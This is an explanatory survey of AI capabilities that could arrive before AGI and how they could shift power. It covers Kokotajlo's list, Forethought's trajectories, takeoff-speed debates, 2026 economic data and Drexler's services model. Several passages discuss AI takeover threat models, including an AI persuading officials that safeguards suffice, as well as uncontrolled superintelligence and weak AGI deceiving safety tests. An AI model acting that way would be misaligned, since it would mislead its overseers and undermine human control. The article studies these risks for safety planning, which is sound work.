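# AI before general intelligence: which capabilities could come first, and how they could shift power

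## What is a pre-AGI possibility, and why does it matter what comes first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and competently perform nearly all the cognitive tasks that people do. A pre-AGI possibility is something that could happen before such a system exists and would change how people build, govern or use it. It may be a capability, such as software that finds security holes in other software; an event, such as an earthquake under an important chip factory; or a social change, such as a collapse of trust in public information. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) is an early collection of 47 of these possibilities. Kokotajlo began it as a project for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

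### The basic terms

An everyday picture of AGI is a temp who could take any desk job, from bookkeeping to translation, and learn it about as fast as a capable person does. Formal definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at them, and scores systems from 0% to 100% with the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Goldstuck, *AI is now superior to humans*). A system could meet the first definition but not the second, because most paid work goes to people who do their own job better than an educated outsider would. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing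 that human cognition is not general either, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

Whether we are still in the period "before AGI" depends on how AGI is defined. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and an early user of the term, disagreed with both men. DeepMind's definition requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, but Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's standard, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that in late November he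 raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so he still saw it as in the future.

Astra's results fit Legg's reading better than Brockman's. According to OpenAI figures listed by the AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks in real software. Such uneven scores make it hard to argue that Astra is competent at about all cognitive tasks.

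Narrow AI is capable in one domain or a few. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Capability and breadth are therefore separate, and a system can be strong enough to upset a balance of power long before it is broad.

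Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It doesn't have to be general. The steam engine did one thing, turning heat into motion, and it changed where people lived and what they did all day.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination if it tried. A government or company could hold such a lead without using it, just as a chess player with a queen and two rooks against a bare king might decline to win or fail to notice the chance.

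The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the deadline for planning is this moment rather than the day AI systems visibly take control, and that it could come years earlier. Someone rowing above a waterfall passes such a point when the current becomes faster than they can row, which may be minutes before the boat goes over. Kokotajlo concedes that the loss may be gradual, with people losing influence over several years and no single date when it happens.

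### Imagining today's world with AGI added

People who reason about AGI tend to imagine it arriving in today's world. When asked how governments would react to the first AGI, they picture today's governments, officials, alliances and newspapers. Kokotajlo called this the default way of thinking, but remarked that almost everyone agrees the world will probably be importantly different by then.

One reader objected to that remark, saying that his own default was a world much like the present one in the ways that matter for strategy. Kokotajlo replied that he had perhaps been overconfident, that he had generalised from the people he had talked to, and that his bar for strategic relevance was low. With the bar that low, the claim requires only that some things relevant to AI will have changed, and some plainly have since 2020. His list includes a rise in public attention to AGI and a change in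 its funding. According to Musser, by September 2026 the idea of AGI had guided trillions of dollars of investment and caused widespread fears of displacement.

Anyone planning for AGI within a year or two has to assume it will arrive in a world much like the present, since little else can change in that time. Familiar institutions are also easier to reason about than invented ones. But the same assumption becomes a problem when AGI is ten years away. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that scenarios resembling the present receive too much attention because a world already transformed by AI is harder to visualise.

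### The list of June 2020

Kokotajlo saw two ways to avoid the habit. One is to reason so abstractly that the conclusions hold whatever happens in the meantime. The other is to list specific changes that might happen and check one's reasoning against them. He usually did the first, so he thought the second might yield some easy gains.

An entry had to be plausible and probably relevant to strategy in AI safety or AI policy. He brainstormed, asked other people, searched the web and went through existing lists, including Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, a list of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the projects of DARPA, the American military research agency. He then narrowed the results by guesswork. He spent little time on any single entry, preferred to include doubtful ones, and told readers to treat the list as "a brainstorm, not a taxonomy". He also added a button that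 generates random futures from the entries, using probabilities he had assigned in a few seconds each.

He sorted the entries into six groups only after he had collected them.

| Group | Entries | Two of them | An effect he suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 8 | Much better computing hardware; consolidation of chip manufacturing | A country that controls the few chip factories could restrict AI research |
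| Technical tools | 7 | Prediction tools; persuasion tools | Governments could use persuasion tools to control their populations |
| Human effectiveness | 8 | Decline of society's ability to find the truth together; drugs that boost mental ability | Better drugs could speed up research in some fields |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 5 | Change in investment; a "warning shot", meaning a convincing real-world failure to make an AI system do as intended | A warning shot could draw more effort into reducing the risk |
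| Precursors to AGI | 8 | High-resolution brain scanning; weak AGI, which is general but less able than a skilled person | Weak AGI could give safety researchers something to test |
| Shifts in the balance of power | 11 | A major leak of AI research; a large war | War could put military uses of AI ahead of safety research |

Several entries on the list are opposites, such as faster progress in hardware and stagnation, or better espionage and better counter-espionage. An entry's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that it will happen.

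The two criteria also need separate evidence, as the entry on theorem provers (programs that construct or check mathematical proofs) shows. According to the entry, powerful provers might help with safety research that involves proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This largely settles whether powerful provers are plausible. Their relevance to safety needs other evidence, because it depends on how much of the work of making AI safe can take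 the form of a proof.

### How an entry could matter, with cheaper hardware as the example

Each entry has letters showing how Kokotajlo thought it could matter. One stands for timelines, or how long advanced AI takes to arrive. Another stands for technical safety, which covers how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and what kind of research that takes. Policy covers how easily the relevant actors can coordinate and which rules would help. He included chaos, or how disorderly the world becomes, because disorder makes wars, new ideologies and shifts of power more likely, and favours flexible plans over plans that depend on a specific prediction. The last letter covers everything else.

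For example, the entry on computing hardware refers to progress at least as fast as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Cheaper computing makes any given AI capability arrive earlier. It also affects technical safety in two ways. First, it favours methods that use a lot of computing, so it influences which kind of AI comes first and therefore which kind researchers have to make safe. Second, it raises the chance of a hardware overhang, in which a lot of computing hardware is available to run powerful AI as soon as somebody writes the software. An AGI that appeared during an overhang could quickly become more capable and prominent, and people would have little time to study the first version before facing many copies.

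On policy, he noted that cheaper hardware could change how much chips matter relative to research talent, but did not say in which direction. If anyone could afford enough chips, export controls on them would lose force and people who know how to train the systems would matter more. But chip factory owners would gain if low prices led developers to methods that need enormous numbers of chips. He did not give this entry the letter for chaos, though cheaper hardware could conceivably lead there by letting many more groups run powerful systems at once.

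Figures from November 2026 allow a partial check. Tim Genewein of the DeepMind Institute estimates that the effective computing power behind AI grew at least tenfold a year over the past decade. IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* gives his breakdown by yearly factors:

1.5 (computing per dollar) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) × 2.5 (investment) ≈ 11

Moore's law implies growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The comparison is loose because Moore's law counts transistors, not computing per dollar, but hardware seems to have met the 2020 bar, and the stagnation that many forecasters then expected did not happen. Hardware still supplied only about a sixth of the growth, measured in doublings. Its share is even smaller if algorithms improved by 3 to 6 times a year, the range given in another account of the same essay, *Что будет после AGI* (2026). Investment has its own entry on the list, but better algorithms,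 the largest of the three factors, do not. Kokotajlo considered including new insights but left them out because they seemed too closely tied to the question of timelines itself.

### Three roles for an early capability

The letters mark where an effect occurs. To compare capabilities, it is more useful to ask how an early one affects the contest over AGI. It can play three distinct roles, which are adapted from Forethought's observation that early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have.

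An early capability can change who holds power only if it reaches some actors sooner than others or serves some better than others. According to Kokotajlo's entry on coordination tools, groups that use them could gain outsized influence if few others do, but conflict could fall overall if most groups use them. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of such a shift in power.

A pre-AGI possibility can change how soon AGI arrives. Research tools and investment speed it up, while a war or an economic collapse could slow it down. If science as a whole stagnates, AI research slows too, which leaves more time for wars, disasters and political upheavals to happen before AGI. The delay doesn't give the other technologies on the list the same advantage, because stagnation also holds them back.

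A pre-AGI possibility can also change how well people respond. Better forecasts or a frightening but survivable accident would improve the response, while addictive technology or a decline in public reasoning would make it worse. The point of no return belongs mainly in this category because it concerns what people are still able to do. Two of the three examples in Kokotajlo's essay on the subject don't require AGI. In one, narrow systems spread through the economy, and the money they earn creates too much political opposition to any slowdown. In the other, persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

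One capability can play all three roles, with conflicting effects. Prediction tools could give an advantage to the few who have them. Investors could learn from them that AGI is within reach and so hasten it. Governments could also use them to see what is coming in time to prepare. Whether such a tool is good or bad for safety depends on which effect is largest, and that depends on who has the tool and what else exists when it appears.

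The order in which capabilities arrive matters. Suppose reliable ways to verify international agreements arrive two years before AI systems that can break into most computers. Governments then have a chance to agree on limits while they still trust their own networks. If the AI systems come first, governments will already suspect every device they own, including the ones used for verification.

Forethought adds that people may be able to influence the order by funding some technologies ahead of others. It also argues that people now have particular reason to work on the earliest changes, because nobody later can do that work for them, whereas later problems will have more people working on them and probably a great deal of AI labour as well. Early changes are also easier to predict. Forethought concedes that the first changes may not be the most important, since small changes tend to come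 before large ones, and that some later problems need an early start. The argument also assumes that early capabilities have time to spread before AGI overtakes them, but they do not in one of the three trajectories that Forethought sketches.

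## Will AI change the world much before AGI arrives?

The three trajectories Forethought sketches differ mainly in how much happens before AGI. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. The world then suddenly faces superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any person, and some may be outside anyone's control.

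In a "turbocharged economy", AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and speed up growth in many industries before any such loop begins. People learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents, systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. Research also speeds up, though it still needs people. Some owners become extremely rich while many workers lose their jobs.

Forethought calls the remaining trajectory "epistemics first", where epistemics means how people find out what is true. AI becomes a background part of how people look for information, make decisions and reach agreements. More capable systems then become part of processes that people already rely on. This could help or harm, since an assistant that tells a minister what a rival country is doing could also mislead her.

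### What each trajectory asks of planners

Before a silent explosion, governments and companies would look much as they do now. In that case, Forethought would put effort into automating safety research, and perhaps into a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent systems can help with them. That only works if the first such systems are safe, so nearly all the work on this path would be to make them safe.

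If AI greatly speeds up economic growth before AGI exists, it would become a much bigger political issue. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* infers that plans needing serious political will might then become more realistic. But governments could also fall behind private groups, so somebody should plan for the possibility that a small group captures a government or that a government stops acting for its citizens. Laws for dealing with AI agents would also be useful, as would ideas for using a huge supply of automated intellectual work.

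If AI that improves people's reasoning and knowledge comes first, people who use the right systems will understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale agreement may become feasible. Forethought would start the groundwork for ambitious coordination now and give less weight to plans that assume institutions will keep gathering information and making decisions as they do today. It would also study risks such as many people trusting assistants that mislead them.

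Someone who plans only for AGI is in effect betting on the silent explosion. Forethought gives two reasons that could justify the bet. Progress to AGI may be too fast for other AI technologies to develop and spread first. Work on this scenario may also have unusual leverage, because few other people would be paying attention and planners can predict background conditions fairly well.

Forethought finds neither reason convincing. Existing systems seem close to those that could drive important changes, and people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. Three years after ChatGPT's release, about a billion people were using chatbots every week. Smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation each went from niche to widespread use in under a decade. Some tools don't need many users. For example, journalists could consult an automated forecaster and report its results, much as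 weather presenters report satellite data.

Forethought responds that other trajectories also offer leverage, and that the measures people propose for a silent explosion often seem underwhelming, though it admits this is a subjective judgement. It doesn't think focusing on the silent explosion is clearly wrong. It calls that path unusually perilous, which is a reason to try to leave it by speeding up other uses of AI.

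### How often technology jumps

Forethought also argues that technological progress rarely has large discontinuities. If so, weaker systems should be good enough to change a lot before AGI exists. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the main attempt to check how rare such discontinuities have been.

The researchers expressed each jump as the number of years by which progress arrived early. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate the extra 200 would have taken a century. Five years have passed anyway, so the jump is worth 95:

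(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Noisy or sparse records can produce enormous apparent jumps that mean little.

Ten events passed both tests, with a large and robust jump in at least one measure.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
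|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
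| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, first gives the number of trends as 37 and later as 38, which matches AI Impacts' count. Both sources also count 53 other events with smaller or less certain jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

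The size of a jump depends on the trend you compare it with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that naval ships had been following.

Suddenness is also different from importance. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was a sudden advance, but it took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and worked for only about a month. Grace calculates that any message over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Penicillin was important, yet it produced no sudden change in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. Smooth progress can therefore still have large consequences, and a sudden jump may matter only to engineers.

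Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But it couldn't fly nearly far enough, and aeroplanes kept getting faster while their range slowly grew. The first aeroplane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted this jump.

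AI agents could follow the same pattern. An agent whose error rate falls a little each year may be worthless to an employer while somebody has to check every step, then suddenly become worth buying once those checks are no longer needed.

Grace also noticed that progress tends to be faster after a jump. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

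Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard way of recognising images, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two trends are too few to say much about AI in general.

The 32% is hard to use as a forecast because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The researchers may also have missed some jumps because they covered only part of the history of some trends, but this is a smaller source of error.

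Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors weren't looking for discontinuities. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the discontinuities looked big to him. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves four of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

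Sempere based this estimate mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgement, and the one-third is an assumption. He raised the estimate to about 30% for AI, without claiming a principled reason. His lower figure is therefore a better guide to technology as a whole than to what he expected from AI.

Another objection is that a graph shows progress as specialists saw it, and the same progress can seem sudden to people who weren't following it. European shipbuilding may have improved steadily for centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once. AI could similarly surprise governments that don't follow it closely, even if its measured capabilities never jump.

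### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

AI researchers have debated the same question in terms of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay. The word "slow" can be confusing here, because he expects AI to have large effects sooner than his opponents do, at least relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

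He starts by observing that a worse version of something is easier to build, so before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly weaker one that is nearly as useful. There is also a financial incentive to build the weaker system first. If a company could raise a given sum to train a system that can take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have raised half as much to train one that can only transform it, and could have collected the profits in between.

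He turned this into a test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve far faster growth than any on record for the whole world.

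Christiano was moderately confident in this view. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, went through the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that weaker systems come first, but denied that their effects must be proportional to their capabilities. As examples, he noted that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon, and that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

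Yudkowsky also used the example of a nuclear reactor, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many neutrons each generation produces for every one in the generation before. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations about 45 are left if this factor is 0.999, and there are about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Raising the factor by a fifth of one percent therefore turns a dying reaction into a runaway one. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold, with the mediocre version arriving perhaps a month before the great one.

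Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they should find the useful intermediate versions that evolution passed over. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the most relevant case. He thought the step from chimpanzee to human shows that a small change in design can produce very broad ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

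The Bitcoin example is weaker because Bitcoin is a single product, while Christiano's claim is about a whole field with many competing firms. Yudkowsky also conceded that industries sometimes earn money on the way to their greatest invention. The reactor is an example of how a feedback loop can turn tiny improvements into enormous ones, but whether AI research is such a loop depends on how far AI can automate its own development.

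They also disagreed about how the world would respond. Christiano expected that in a slow takeoff people would be alarmed well before the most dangerous systems existed, and policymakers would have some time to act. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when rich countries failed to build many more vaccine factories even in an emergency. Gradual change could even dull the alarm, because every year that AI spreads without a disaster makes the people who warn about it look more foolish.

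Yudkowsky also objected to the economic measure itself. He argued that regulators and property law limit growth more than a shortage of intelligence does. If scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, designing one in an hour changes little when trials and approvals take months. He therefore expected output to stay near its usual trend until a superintelligence killed everyone.

### Why gradual progress might show up late

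Christiano's test can fail even if AI improves gradually. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. The AI part can grow very fast for years and still be too small to notice, until it quickly overtakes the rest.

A reply there, apparently by Christiano, puts numbers on this. Suppose AI can simply replace people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output be 100 and let AI output triple every year:

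| Year | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. Over the four years before that, it also grows to slightly more than double, once ordinary growth in human output is included, so takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only 33, and total output would fall well short of doubling over the preceding four years. That would count as a fast takeoff, even though growth would be smooth throughout.

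Much depends on whether AI output grows faster or slower than threefold a year. If people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, the economy gains more from early systems and takeoff is slower. The reply assumes some of this effect, while a separate comment answering it calls the effect small enough to ignore.

The reply raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary. It puts the chance that AI seems to advance suddenly without warning below 10%. By then the two sides disagreed more about what a fast takeoff would look like than about the test.

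In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, even gradual change happens quickly. According to the summary in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Systems well beyond human ability would follow within another year. Many governments take about three years to pass and begin enforcing one large law.

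### The point of no return may come before the growth

Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, for a reason that would hold even if everyone agreed on the arithmetic. He thinks the point of no return is what matters for planning, and it could easily come before growth speeds up.

Advances in AI could lead both to faster world economic growth and to a political or military takeover, but the two may need different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up world growth, companies have to design and test products, build factories and win customers from established rivals. A takeover may need fewer people to change what they do. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for it if it gave very good advice.

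An AI system that works against human interests might succeed without seizing anything if it persuades officials that existing safeguards work and that the people asking for more are too anxious. Kokotajlo also imagines rival powers keeping their best AI secret, so that little of it reaches the market.

His historical precedent is European empire. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. World economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and he doesn't claim that the point of no return must come before faster growth. It could come at the same time or years later. But if the order is uncertain, ordinary growth figures are no evidence that the point of no return is still far off.

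He would define a slow takeoff by conditions that matter more directly than GDP: whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, whether the leading systems differ from one another, how many projects are close to the lead, how worried people are, and how strange the world has already become. These conditions are much harder to measure. An economist can look up world output, but two well-informed people could disagree for years about whether a failure was serious enough to count as a warning.

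### What the economic data show

World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, so neither of Christiano's doublings has happened. This can't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, because both expected ordinary growth at this stage. Revenue is a better early sign. According to the reply about takeoff speeds, the biggest question is probably how much general AI systems will earn before they transform the economy. Tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave it uncertain whether takeoff will be slow.

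By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of about US$100 billion, roughly a thousandth of world output. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure for August. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives Anthropic's for the end of July, based on an unnamed source. The combined revenue is far too small to settle whether AI will change the world much before AGI arrives.

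The speed of growth is more striking than the totals. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). It had doubled again by August. That is close to tripling every year, the rate at which the simple model switches from slow to fast. Starting from a thousandth of world output, six or seven more years of tripling would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy. Few things triple for that long, and revenue is only a rough stand-in for output, but the calculation shows that small totals don't rule out a large change soon.

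The change is slower inside companies. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large firms are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

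In software, some of the gain from AI may be lost because coding is only one step in making a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps.

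The clearest sign of disruption is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find a similar loss across the workforce. The gap alone doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because the exposed jobs may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. If AI is the cause, it has begun to affect who gets a first job, although it has not yet visibly changed world output.

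These figures don't fit any one of Forethought's trajectories. AI's effects are already too large for a "silent explosion" in the strict sense, but growth is too ordinary for a "turbocharged economy". A billion weekly chatbot users could be the start of "epistemics first", although the number of users is little evidence of whether people are making better decisions.

### Slow diffusion, and where it may not apply

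In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the main argument for expecting the slow figures to stay slow. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. A better model speeds up the first two stages, but the last two move only as fast as people and organisations change their habits.

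Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electric power. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they gave machines their own motors, rearranged the factory floor and trained workers differently, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, and longer ones where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

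They also think user counts overstate how far AI has spread. In one survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same caution applies to Forethought's figure of a billion weekly users. Forethought would reply that AI can spread through products people already have, as spam filters did through email, and that an assistant can help its user switch to new tools.

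The flat share of firms reporting higher profits and the gap between code written and software released support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The growth in revenue is harder for them to explain, though customers can spend heavily on a tool years before they learn to use it well. Their argument would fail more clearly if AI agents started reorganising work in place of people, because the delays they describe depend on how fast people work.

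Even if they are right about the economy, the delay in adopting AI depends on how many people have to agree. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis needs regulators, insurers, doctors and patients to accept it. An AI company can start using its own model for research the same day. A hacker needs nobody's approval, and an army can order its units to adopt a system that civilian firms would discuss for years. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses therefore makes Kokotajlo's ordering more plausible, since AI could shift power between companies or states while GDP is still growing at 3% a year.

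## What incomplete forms of general intelligence could come first?

An army or an AI company could use an incomplete AGI before a complete one exists. Such a system might be able to attempt every task people do but do most of them badly, cost too much for ordinary use, or need years to learn each new job. Kokotajlo's 2020 list has a separate entry for each of these possibilities.

### Weak, expensive and slow AGI

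Weak AGI is less able than a skilled person, but it could still take over many jobs if it is cheaper or faster. Suppose a bookkeeping system makes twice as many mistakes as a clerk but costs a hundredth as much. A firm could run it three times on every account, compare the results to find mistakes, and still save nearly all of the clerk's wages. The comparison would miss any mistake that all three runs made.

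Weak AGI would give safety researchers a system to test, but the results might not carry over to stronger systems, since a method that detects clumsy deception can fail when a system deceives more skillfully. Kokotajlo also thought weak AGI might inspire a movement for robot rights or a movement against AI.

Expensive AGI is more intelligent than any person but stays expensive for a long time. Like the million-dollar-a-day adviser in Kokotajlo's argument about takeovers, it would be worth paying for only for high-stakes work, such as designing a weapon or a very valuable medicine. The high price would give developers time to test their safety plans before the system was widely used. It would also limit superhuman advice to the few who could afford it, so this form seems the most likely of the three to shift power.

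Slow AGI is as intelligent as the smartest people but takes much longer than today's AI to train and to learn. Kokotajlo suggested that it might be easier to understand and control, because people would have more time to react. They could lose that extra time once the system is trained. If a system took ten years to learn surgery, its owner could then copy it in an afternoon, and every copy could start work at once.

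### Many services instead of one agent

All three forms assume a single system that does everything. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned this assumption. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited task with limited resources. Together they can do everything people do, including building new services. In a talk at the conference EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI.

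One of his examples is translation. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another, so it doesn't need to plan beyond that text. A system can therefore have extensive knowledge of the world without having long-term goals.

Drexler argued that AI services would come before self-improving agents because people will automate human tasks bit by bit. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that machines don't yet do, so people will automate them without needing a single system that rewrites itself. By the time somebody could build a self-improving agent, the same technology could more easily provide services, and a service that builds new services would already offer whatever made the agent attractive. Drexler therefore expected such agents, if they came at all, to enter a world that already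 had superhuman AI, including security services that could restrain them. He still considered this world dangerous, since the same services could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build.

Richard Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher, accepted part of the forecast. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he found it plausible that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to do most of their work, without understanding the law as they do.

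But Ngo doubted that the services would stay separate. To write about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to divide that work among systems with clearly defined jobs. Many services would also need the same underlying abilities, so combining the services would be more efficient. Companies would also remove people who slowed the services down. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy has no reason to stay, and the company might end up with one system pursuing a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

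The writer Gwern Branwen makes a broader case for agents. A tool provides information and leaves the action to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent acts, as a self-driving car does. In Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the economic argument is that people want to arrive, and directions are only a substitute. People also limit how fast a process can run. Even if AI does its own part instantly, the gain can't exceed this limit:

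maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the original time that people take)

If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Humans also gradually became the limiting factor in chess games where players could use computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who lost.

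Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system can learn more from the same resources if it chooses which data to study, how long to think and which outside software to use. An agent can also decline to act and perform just as a tool would, so once it has enough experience to know when to hold back, it should never do worse. This second argument shows only that agents can match tools on performance. A hospital may care more about the worst mistake than the average result, and Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

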